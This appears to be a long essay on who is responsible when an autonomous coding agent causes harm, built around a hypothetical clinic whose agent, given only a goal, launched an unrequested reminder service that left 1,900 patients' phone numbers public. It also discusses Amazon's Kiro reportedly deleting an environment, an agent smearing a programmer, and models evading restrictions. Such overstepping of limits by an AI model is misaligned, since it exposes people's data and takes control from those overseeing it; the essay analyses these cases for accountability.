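1. Stop writes. Pause the agent, any automatic repairs and then the service, so that nothing sends, changes or deletes data. An agent that still has its original goal might otherwise restart the service, much as the healthcare platform's monitor kept "repairing" legitimate work. If outsiders can read private data, block their access before doing anything else.
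2. Revoke credentials. Cancel each key with the company that issued it, because deleting the key from a file leaves it valid. Check whether another service uses the same key, and keep one login under a person's control for the remaining steps.
3. Preserve evidence. Copy the access logs, settings, code and session records before deleting anything. Without them, nobody may be able to establish who read the data or why the agent built the service.
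4. Tell those affected what happened, which data it involved and what they can do. The law may also require the operator to notify a regulator by a deadline.
5. Remove copies from backups, staging, the agent's working files and any company that received the data. Keep only the evidence, in a restricted place and with a deletion date.
6. Cancel payments. This comes last because closing an account can destroy logs that an investigator still needs. Keep any domain name or phone number for a while, so that a stranger cannot take it over and impersonate the service.

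One named person should be in charge during an incident. Barnes and colleagues warn that unclear authority between an agent and the engineer on call can delay a fix or lead the two to take conflicting actions. Pausing the agent first removes that problem, but the clinic then needs someone who can operate the accounts without the agent.

### The clinic's Monday

Three weeks after the agent's weekend of work, the clinic's shutdown might go like this:

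- 9:10 a.m. A patient phones to say that she searched for her own number and found it online in a list with the clinic's name on it. The receptionist has never heard of such a list and fetches the practice manager.
- 9:20 a.m. The clinic's part-time programmer opens the address without logging in and sees patients' names and numbers. He takes a screenshot, signs in to the database company as the account's owner and blocks public access. By 9:25 the page no longer opens.
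- 9:30 a.m. He pauses the agent and finds the daily job that sends the texts, due to run again at 4 p.m. He switches it off. The practice manager opens a register entry, three weeks late, and starts writing down each action and its time.
- 9:45 a.m. He revokes the keys for the database and the messaging company, and withdraws the agent's access to the appointment records. He checks that the clinic's booking system still works.
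- 10 a.m. He copies the logs, database settings, code and the agent's session records to a folder that only he and the practice manager can open. The database company keeps access logs for just seven days. They show two downloads from unfamiliar addresses, but nobody can tell what happened in the previous two weeks. The clinic has to assume that strangers have all 1,900 numbers.
- 11:30 a.m. The practice manager decides to close the service. She likes the idea of reminders, but the clinic's booking system may be able to send them without a second database. She asks the clinic's lawyer whom it must notify and by when.
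- Noon. Two receptionists begin phoning the 60 patients with appointments on Tuesday. With two minutes for each call, they finish in an hour.
- 2 p.m. The clinic begins contacting all 1,900 patients, using the method each has chosen in their records, in case relatives would see a text. The message explains what strangers may have seen, warns about callers pretending to be from the clinic, and gives the usual reception number. It contains no link, because a fraudster's message probably would.
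- 4 p.m. The programmer watches the time of the daily job pass without any texts going out. He then deletes the live database, its backup, the staging copy and the agent's export of the numbers. The messaging company also has a list of recipients, so he asks it to delete that and to confirm in writing.
- 5 p.m. He tries the old address and both revoked keys from a computer outside the clinic, and all three fail. The practice manager cancels the database account and the messaging plan but keeps the number that sent the reminders. Some patients have been replying to it to cancel appointments, so he forwards the replies to reception.
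- Tuesday, 9 a.m. The messaging company confirms the deletion, and overnight logs show no new attempts by the agent to reach the patient records. The practice manager marks the service as closed and sets a date to delete the evidence, subject to the lawyer's advice. Reception has already received three replies to the old reminders, including one from a patient who wants to move Thursday's appointment.

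## Who is morally responsible when an agent's own project causes harm

Some of the 1,900 patients will want to know whose fault the leak was. The practice manager could truthfully tell them that nobody at the clinic had asked for the reminder service, known about it or chosen to leave its database open. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave an argument that seems to lead from there to the conclusion that nobody is to blame. It goes roughly like this:

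1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines act in ways that nobody controls or can predict.
3. A machine cannot be responsible for anything itself.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias defends the first two steps in detail. He leaves the third mostly unstated, because he is interested in the people around the machine.

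### How programmers lose control

On Matthias's account, the maker of a machine normally transfers control to its operator along with the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

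In a paper more than 20 years old, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as programming methods change. A programmer who writes every line can also inspect and correct every line. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned in the same way, and if the network keeps learning in use, earlier test results may no longer hold. In genetic programming, where software evolves other software by trial and error, the programmer ends up with "a machine that programs itself", which is also a fair description of a coding agent.

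Several of Matthias's reasons fail in the clinic's case, though. He points out that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast or knows more than they do, and gives the example of software that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. But the reminder service ran for three weeks, and someone with a browser could have found its fault in ten minutes. The model inside the agent is opaque, but the code and database settings it produced were ordinary ones that people can inspect and correct. Matthias also thinks society cannot do without learning machines for tasks like medical diagnosis, but the clinic could have had its receptionists phone people with reminders.

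The clinic's agent probably doesn't learn in Matthias's sense either, since the model normally stays the same between updates. It was unpredictable mainly because the clinic gave it an open-ended goal and many ways to pursue it. The clinic chose both, so it had more control over the agent than the lift's maker had over a lift already in service.

### Whether a general warning is foresight enough

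The clinic could have predicted that an agent with a goal, a free weekend and access to patient records might build something unexpected, though not the reminder service specifically. Matthias would not count that general expectation as foresight. In a footnote, he considers someone who knows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible.

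People can be at fault for harm that was not certain to happen. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance of exposing patient data on any given weekend. Nobody can predict which weekend it will happen, but the chance of at least one exposure over 50 weekends is about 64%. A clinic that knew this and took no precautions could hardly excuse itself by saying the exposure was unexpected.

A good test of whether a harm was foreseeable enough to blame someone for it is whether a careful person would have foreseen enough to take a precaution that would have prevented it. If it were always enough to foresee that something unexpected would happen, employers would be to blame for anything their staff did, since that is true of every new employee. But the test can't require foreseeing the exact event, because no one could have predicted that the agent would create a public database of 1,900 phone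 numbers on a particular Saturday.

By this test, even the vague prediction gave the clinic enough reason to look at what its agent had built by Monday morning. Looking would have revealed the service three weeks before the leak. The clinic would have needed a more specific worry, that agents often leave data open to strangers, to have reason to test the database from outside. A practice manager may never have heard of the Moltbook exposure or the studies of insecure applications. The company that sold her the agent should have heard of them, so it had more reason than the clinic to foresee this fault.

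The test can also clear an operator. Suppose the clinic had written the half-page mandate, withheld the phone numbers and checked the agent's work on Monday, but over the weekend the agent had broken into the booking system through a flaw nobody knew about. The vague prediction would still have come true, but the clinic would already have taken the precautions justified by that prediction, so blaming it would make little sense.

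### Blame for earlier choices

The first premise, that responsibility requires control and knowledge, is also compatible with blaming someone who had no control at the moment of harm. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we blame him for driving while exhausted. Similarly, the clinic can be responsible for what it did before the agent started and after it finished.

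The clinic created a risk by giving the agent patient records and working credentials, it set a target without giving the agent a mandate, and nobody checked what the agent had done. The last failure seems the worst. A clinic new to agents might not know how to write a mandate, but most employers would ask a new worker what they had done over their first weekend.

Many developers don't always check AI-written code, even when they don't trust it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

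People can also take on responsibility in advance through a role, which makes it clear who must answer if something goes wrong. The clinic accepted a duty to protect its patients' information when it began collecting that information, whatever software it later used. If the practice manager had put her name in the register as the service's owner, she would have accepted a narrower duty to look after that service.

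Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. He adapts a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand that the driver explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care. On this view, someone is answerable if they caused the harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

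Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as a genuine form of responsibility, and he presents his case as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. The idea explains why it would be callous for the driver to call the death bad luck and walk away. Kiener applies it to AI and concludes that too many people are responsible rather than too few. But it only establishes who owes an explanation. Patients who want to blame someone would still need to find a fault, and there were several at the clinic.

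Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts other writers by whether they doubt that gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap at all. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but thinks we need not be too concerned about them. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some are welcome, because machines could relieve people of choices where every option wrongs someone. His argument doesn't apply to leaving a database open, which was not such a choice.

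Königs's view is easier to accept in the case of the clinic that took every precaution. Even if nobody there deserves blame, the patients still need a warning and help, and the clinic can provide both.

### Whether the agent could be responsible

The agent chose the project, carried it out and could have asked first, which could be a reason to hold it responsible. It can also produce reasons for what it did. People blame companies, which have no feelings of their own, so a lack of feelings may not rule out blaming an agent. If responsibility is a social practice that can change, people might extend it to agents as they once extended it to companies.

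However, a company has money to compensate people, records that outlast any employee, and members who can feel ashamed and change its rules. The clinic's agent has no money of its own and may not remember the weekend in its next session. Its provider could retrain it, but that is more like repairing a machine than holding someone to account.

Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that only those who can be punished can be responsible, and that machines cannot be punished. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant emphasise vulnerability. As Giessler (2026) summarises their view in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, accountability depends on both sides having something to lose, such as relationships or a reputation. The agent apparently has nothing to lose from a leak, while the patients have a lot to lose.

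These objections seem stronger than the case for blaming present agents, although they would weaken if agents turned out to be able to suffer. The clinic's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the agent is also to blame. Similarly, an employer who gives an unsupervised trainee access to patient records is to blame for doing so, even if the trainee is also to blame for misusing them.

### Problems that resemble a responsibility gap

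In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software. At the clinic, a director might have set the target, the practice manager passed it to the agent and the programmer created the credentials, while engineers elsewhere trained the model and chose the database's default settings. Unlike the people in Matthias's argument, these people may together have had all the control and knowledge they needed.

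Giessler attributes to Luciano Floridi the idea that responsibility can "evaporate" when many people are involved, because each person's share is too small to matter. But shares don't have to shrink as more people become involved. If two lifeguards both ignore a swimmer in trouble, neither is only half to blame. The practical difficulty is finding out what each person did, and good records make that easier.

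Sometimes people blame the wrong person instead. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the nearest human operator is held responsible for a failure despite having had limited control. If the agent had opened the database account under the programmer's login, the logs would have shown his name, and the director might have blamed him for a service he had never heard of.

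Naming an owner in the register could also create a crumple zone, if the clinic makes one person the owner of 40 services and gives her no time to check them. But a person close to a failure isn't always a scapegoat. A reviewer who had an hour and the necessary access but approved the service after a minute deserves some of the blame.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a different problem, in which someone approves every change but nobody is in a position to judge it. They define authority as the formal right to make a decision, and capacity as the ability to understand it well enough, in the time available, to take responsibility for it. For a decision D and any person or body E, their definition is:

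Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A decision can take effect when nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it. They argue that this must happen when agents produce decisions much faster than people can check them. Beyond some threshold, which they don't estimate, reviewers have too little time to understand any single change and approve it because the tests passed. Better tools or training can raise the threshold but not remove it.

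Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day and needs 25 minutes to understand a change, so she can check 12 properly. If agents submit 60, she could read the 12 riskiest properly and leave the others unapproved, or spend five minutes on each and understand none of them. She is likely to approve all 60 only if someone expects her to, and Romanchuk and Bondar include pressure for speed among their conditions. Whoever applies that pressure can be responsible for the result, even if no reviewer can be responsible for each change.

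This fits their proposal to make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system instead of each approval. They also claim, without offering data, that adding automated checks makes matters worse because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, human comments did become rarer as AI review spread, but the growing number of pull requests could explain that by itself.

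The clinic's practice manager had the authority to stop the service and could have checked it, but nobody had told her there was anything to decide. The clinic did not have a large number of approvals to handle.

### The disputed AWS outage

In December 2025, customers in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. Amazon's explanation for the outage differs from the one in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

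Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

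Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It had since required peer review for access to production. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

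Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but called its involvement a coincidence. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Accounts of the second incident also conflict. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of December are mostly compatible, since an engineer with excessive permissions can run an agent that then makes a destructive choice. Amazon's comparison with other tools is right about the permissions, because anyone or anything that held them could have deleted the environment. But the comparison doesn't explain why the deletion happened. A person with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and its initiative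 would have been in using an unrequested means to complete an assigned task.

It is also unclear which user made the "user error". If the engineer did not know how much the role allowed, the fault may lie with whoever configured it, or with the managers who let engineers skip the second approval. Blaming only the engineer would then seem to make them a moral crumple zone. But Amazon did not name anyone, and it changed the approval process, which suggests it also found a fault in its procedures.

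The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the later safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. They seem consistent with it insofar as peer review can also catch human mistakes. But they also show that Amazon could have prevented the outage with a fairly ordinary step. Because Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and ran the platform, outsiders can hold it responsible without deciding which part of the company was at fault.

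To settle that, an investigator would need the engineer's instructions, Kiro's session log and the history of the misconfigured role. The public has Amazon's statement and anonymous accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product. Employees who dislike the company's push for AI tools may prefer one that blames Kiro.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. The published reports don't establish whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect the tools.

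### A method for dividing responsibility

It is easier to divide responsibility for particular failures than for a harm as a whole. At the clinic there were at least three: the agent copied phone numbers into a new database without asking, it left the database open, and nobody noticed for three weeks. For each failure, an investigator can ask four questions about the operator, the provider, the platform and any reviewer:

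- Control: what could they decide or change?
- Knowledge: what did they know, and what should someone in their position have known?
- Prevention: could they have stopped this failure at a reasonable cost?
- Benefit: what did they gain from the arrangement that created the risk?

Someone deserves blame for a failure if they could reasonably have prevented it and knew, or should have known, enough to try. Benefiting from the project doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, but it is a good reason to expect them to help repair the harm, even if they were careful. Otherwise the patients are left with the harm from a risk that others took for their own gain. Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%, since two parties can each have been able to prevent the same failure.

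The investigator should then check the result for the problems described above. If someone is blamed for more than their time, authority or information allowed them to prevent, some of that blame belongs to whoever set those limits. If no one is blamed for a failure, the investigator should ask who ought to have made someone responsible for preventing it. This will usually be the operator.

At the clinic, the operator is mainly to blame for the three weeks, because no one else could be expected to check what the clinic was running. The operator shares the blame for the copied numbers with the provider, whose agent started a lasting service without asking. Blame for the open database is harder to assign. The provider should have known that agents often make this mistake, and the platform is partly to blame if its databases were open by default or it gave no clear warning. The clinic is also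 at fault for having no reviewer.

The division changes with the agent's initiative, even if the harm stays the same. Suppose the same 1,900 numbers leak from the same open database in four versions of the story:

| What the clinic told the agent | Operator | Provider | Platform | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree: "Build a text reminder service" | To blame if it never said who may read the data or had access tested | To blame if it knew its agent often left data open and gave no warning | To blame for unsafe defaults or hidden warnings | To blame for approving without testing access, if they had the time and skill |
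| Second degree: "Build some software that reduces missed appointments" | Also to blame if nobody examined the agent's choice before release | Also to blame if its agent tends to choose risky products without pointing out the risk | The same | Should also have asked whether the product should exist |
| Third degree: "Reduce missed appointments" | To blame for broad access without a mandate, and for not looking afterwards | A larger share, because the agent launched a service without asking | Also to blame if it let an agent open an account with no person's consent | Nobody had the job, which is the operator's failure |
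| Fourth degree: "Reduce missed appointments, but create no databases" | Little blame if it backed the ban with technical limits and checked; more if it relied on the prompt | Usually the largest share, because the agent broke a clear order | Also to blame if a barrier it supplied failed through carelessness | To blame only for ignoring a warning they could have acted on |

The operator's responsibility shifts from the product to the access and supervision it gave the agent, and the provider's responsibility grows. At the fourth degree, a provider that had seen earlier models get around restrictions would find it hard to call the event unforeseeable, and so would an operator who had read about those incidents and still relied on an instruction in a prompt. In all four versions, the clinic must warn and help its patients because it held their numbers and stood to gain from fewer missed appointments.

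The same questions apply within an organisation. If the director told the practice manager to start using the agent by Friday, gave her no training and refused to pay for a programmer's time, most of the clinic's blame belongs to the director. If the manager was offered training and a programmer's time but turned them down because the weekend was coming, more of the blame belongs to her.

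## What contracts and the law say about who pays

The clinic's patients can recover money only from someone who has a legal duty to pay, who may not be the one most to blame. Contracts govern most claims between the clinic and its suppliers. Patients' claims depend more on tort law, which covers harms between people who may have no contract with each other, and on statutes on data protection and defective products.

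### What providers promise their customers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read them separately for clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegation, then discussed the doubtful cases. They found that the terms were largely the same across the nine tools. Users may keep and use whatever the tool produces, and are responsible for making sure it is correct and lawful. Replit and Cursor also require users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses from certain claims.

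Treude mainly criticizes these terms for treating everything an agent does as the user's own use of a tool. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, but makes less sense when an agent plans and deploys a product. Under such terms, it would hardly matter that nobody at the clinic had asked for a reminder service. The findings are preliminary, and the only document for Amazon's tool is a service-level agreement from 2023. Providers also revise their terms often.

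OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, now include a clause specifically for agents. Users are responsible for what OpenAI's dots and other agentic features do on their behalf, including any purchases. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions. The terms recognise delegation, which meets part of Treude's objection, but they still hold the user responsible. After an accident, OpenAI could also argue that the customer had agreed to review the agent's work. Customers who do review it would be wise to record what they checked, since Farrag and Saber found no record of such checks in the documentation of four other coding tools.

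Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, make users responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Anthropic warns that these may not work as the user intended. It disclaims liability as far as the law allows, and limits any remaining liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the six months before the loss arose, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, or about six cents for each of the clinic's 1,900 patients.

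Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms cover Claude Code on Team and Enterprise plans or through the API, its connection for developers. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, the commercial terms cap liability at the fees paid over 12 months and make neither side liable for indirect losses such as lost profits or data. Under that cap, a clinic paying $500 a month could recover at most $6,000. If the practice manager had signed up with a personal subscription instead, the clinic might have to rely on the consumer terms without realising it. Customers of Anthropic's Irish company have separate consumer terms, so the $100 figure may not apply to them.

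OpenAI does promise to indemnify some business customers, but only against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The promise lapses in any of six situations:

- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- The customer switched off or ignored citation, filtering or safety features.
- Someone modified the output, or used it in combination with products that OpenAI did not supply.
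- The customer had no right to use the input.
- The claim concerns a trademark that the customer used in trade.
- The output came from a third party's offering.

The third exclusion could remove much of the protection for software, because almost every program runs alongside another company's products, though a court might read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its services from the indemnity. The indemnity would not help the clinic anyway, because a complaint about leaked phone numbers is not an intellectual property claim.

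Some terms would have forbidden the reminder service. OpenAI lets customers build and publish websites inside ChatGPT, but *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* bars those sites from processing Protected Health Information, the US legal term for identifiable patient data. If the clinic's agent had built the service there, loading the first patient's number would probably have broken the contract. OpenAI also says that under the *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), the customer is the "data controller" for information collected from visitors, so the customer is responsible for complying with data protection law.

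### Why these terms do not bind a patient

A contract generally limits the rights of only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic's cap applies to its liability "to you", meaning the customer. A patient whose number leaked did not agree to the contract, so she can sue the provider for her whole loss if she has a legal basis for the claim.

The contract can still determine who ends up paying, and under Anthropic's consumer terms the clinic would bear nearly all the loss. Suppose each of the 1,900 patients is entitled to $100, or $190,000 in total. If they recover it from the clinic, the clinic could get back no more than $120 from Anthropic. If they recover it from Anthropic, Anthropic could demand the $190,000 from the clinic, plus legal fees, because customers agree to cover claims arising from products they build with its services.

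The contract may not settle who pays. Its terms apply only as far as the law permits, and many legal systems restrict clauses that excuse a company's own serious fault. The clinic may also go bankrupt, in which case patients who had sued only the clinic would go without compensation. If they had won against the provider, the provider would have to pay them and try to recover the money from the bankrupt clinic. Patients therefore have a practical reason to sue the provider as well, even if their case against it is weaker.

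Better contracts alone cannot settle who pays. Mackey's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* describes model contracts that Japan's government has issued to help AI developers and their customers divide the risks, but these contracts do not cover harm to third parties.

### Whether an operator can blame the agent

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discount. The airline refused the discount, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian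 dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was also doing the job the airline had given it, answering customers' questions. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is therefore good authority for the modest point that a company cannot deny responsibility for its software, but it does not settle who is liable when an agent starts a project it was not assigned.

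Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defense that the AI caused it autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The clinic's agent clearly meets the law's definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces and which covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

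The law removes only one defence, and a patient still has to prove the rest of her case. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available.

The clinic could not defend itself in court by saying that "the agent did it on its own", but it could argue that no reasonable clinic would have expected the database of phone numbers to be public. In practice the two arguments overlap, and defendants will probably try to present the first as the second. A court could separate them by asking what the clinic could have known and done, however independently the agent acted. The second argument also gets weaker as more incidents are published.

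The remaining defences include the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The clinic could use this to blame the provider or the database company. It probably could not blame the agent, which is neither a person nor, in the usual legal sense, an entity. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent, the patients might never collect that share. Courts have had little time to interpret the statute, so this reading is untested.

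European data protection law has a comparable rule for employees. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on a software agent that failed to follow a prompt, but it is hard to see why that should give a company a better excuse than an employee's failure to follow instructions.

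### Whether a software agent is an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. The standard American summary of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts often follow although it is not a statute. Under section 1.01, agency arises when the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot consent, so a software agent is not an agent in this sense. Powell, in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, similarly reads the Restatement as treating programs as instruments of the person who uses them.

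If that is right, what the clinic does through its agent is the clinic's own act, much as if the practice manager had filled in the database company's sign-up page herself. The clinic could hardly avoid paying by saying that a program had clicked the button. It is less clear whether the clinic would be bound if the agent had broken a written mandate by opening the account.

Desai and Riedl still find agency law useful as a list of problems that designers should solve. One is how much authority a vague instruction gives. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, a human agent may do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, even if the principal never mentioned it. In their example, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that costs $150, though others charge $100 and $75. He probably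 has the authority to choose it, because the task is urgent and nobody mentioned cost.

By the same test, a human assistant told to reduce missed appointments could reasonably phone patients the day before. She could hardly assume she was free to copy 1,900 patients' numbers to an outside company without asking. The comparison is a sensible guide to what the clinic's agent should have done, but it does not decide the patients' claims. A human agent who exceeds her authority can lose her pay or be sued by the principal, and Desai and Riedl point out that such penalties have no effect on software.

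*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) favors treating AI like an employee. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The article argues that this comparison fits AI better than comparisons with products or animals, and would let victims obtain a remedy.

The choice matters most for an operator that took every sensible precaution, such as a clinic whose agent got the numbers through a flaw nobody knew about. If the agent is only a tool, the patients would have to show that the clinic was careless, and they would probably fail. If it is like an employee, the clinic would have to pay, provided a court considered the project part of the agent's job. A reasonable argument for that result is that the clinic chose to use the agent, stood to gain from it and could buy insurance, while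 the patients had no say.

Mackey objects that vicarious liability, the wider category that includes *respondeat superior*, requires a human who is primarily responsible for the harm, and concludes that it is legally difficult to hold anyone liable when an AI acts independently. The first point is a real obstacle, since the doctrine normally starts from an employee's wrongdoing, and a court would have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by software. But the conclusion goes too far, because the patients could sue the real clinic for its own carelessness in handing over the records and failing to look at the results, without treating the agent as anyone's employee.

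The company behind the software can be a legal agent, because the law treats a company as a person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, as an "agent" of the employers that used it. Chang (2026) reports that in July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the whole case, and that in May 2025 it allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications. Both rulings are procedural, and neither establishes that the software discriminated against anyone. The applicant's theory depends on American employment statutes that expressly mention agents, so it would not easily apply to a leak of phone numbers.

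### How careful an operator has to be

California's general rule is that people must pay for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill restates it. A common way to think about ordinary care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

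B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose, using invented figures, that a weekend of unsupervised work has a 2% chance of exposing the data of 1,900 patients, at a loss of $100 each. The total loss would be $190,000, so the expected loss is $3,800. If an hour's check on Monday costs $50 and catches half of such problems, it prevents an expected loss of $1,900. Leaving out the check would be careless even if the expected loss it prevented were ten times smaller.

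The formula is less helpful when nobody knows P, as is usual with a new kind of agent. The provider can still estimate P better than the clinic can, because it sees how its agent behaves for thousands of customers.

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, suggests looking at how the law treats dogs and their wild relatives. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by "domesticity", meaning how firmly a responsible person controls them, and by dangerousness:

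| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

Weinstock offers this as an analogy and does not attach a standard of care to each animal, but traditional common law has standards that one could borrow. Someone who keeps a wild animal must generally pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The owner of a domestic animal is liable without fault only if they knew it was unusually dangerous, although many American states, including California, have stricter rules for dog bites. Under the domestic-animal rule, the clinic would be in a much worse position if its agent had contacted patients unasked the month before. The provider might be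 liable if its own tests had shown that the agent tended to leave databases open.

One weakness of the analogy is that an agent's dangerousness depends heavily on what its operator lets it do, whereas a dog's breed stays the same whatever its owner allows. The same model is fairly harmless with a copy of the appointment records and much more dangerous with patients' phone numbers and a key to a messaging company's service. Weinstock similarly says that access to money makes an agent more dangerous. A court would therefore have to examine the agent's permissions in each case, roughly as it would in an ordinary negligence claim.

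Weinstock is more worried about agents with no owner to sue. He imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another, until nobody can connect the harm with a person. He also describes agents that somebody started and forgot, which he compares to stray dogs. The reminder service was similar, but its accounts were in the clinic's name. Stricter liability doesn't help a victim who cannot find a defendant, so identification has to come first. Weinstock suggests that a bank could block unidentified agents from its website, and that a shop could let them browse but not buy.

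He also thinks the law may one day need to let AI systems sue and be sued, as companies can. Desai and Riedl warn that this could shield people from liability and weaken accountability. Mackey reports the practical objection that an AI cannot pay damages, so an owner or insurer would pay anyway. Of these proposals, ordinary negligence seems to best fit an agent like the clinic's, which has an identifiable owner. It leaves patients without compensation when everyone was careful, but insurance may be an easier way to cover those cases than making AI systems legal persons.

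### Whether the service is a product

A product liability claim lets an injured person recover compensation without proving carelessness, as long as a defect in the product caused the harm. EU Directive 2024/2853 extends these rules to software. Mackey compares a defective AI system under the new rules to a defective microwave oven.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Patients would sue under the national law, and if their country misses the deadline, they generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

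The next problem is to identify the manufacturer. Under the directive, this can be whoever develops a product, has one made and markets it under their own name, or develops one for their own use. That leaves several possibilities for the reminder service:

- The clinic may be the manufacturer, because its agent developed the service for the clinic's own use. It would seem odd to call a doctor's practice a software manufacturer, but the definition has no exception for organisations that didn't mean to become one.
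- The provider is the manufacturer of the agent. A patient could argue that the agent was defective because it opened a database to the public. She would have to show that the harm came from the agent itself and not from the way the clinic used it.
- The database company could be liable for a defective component, for instance if its default settings were unsafe.
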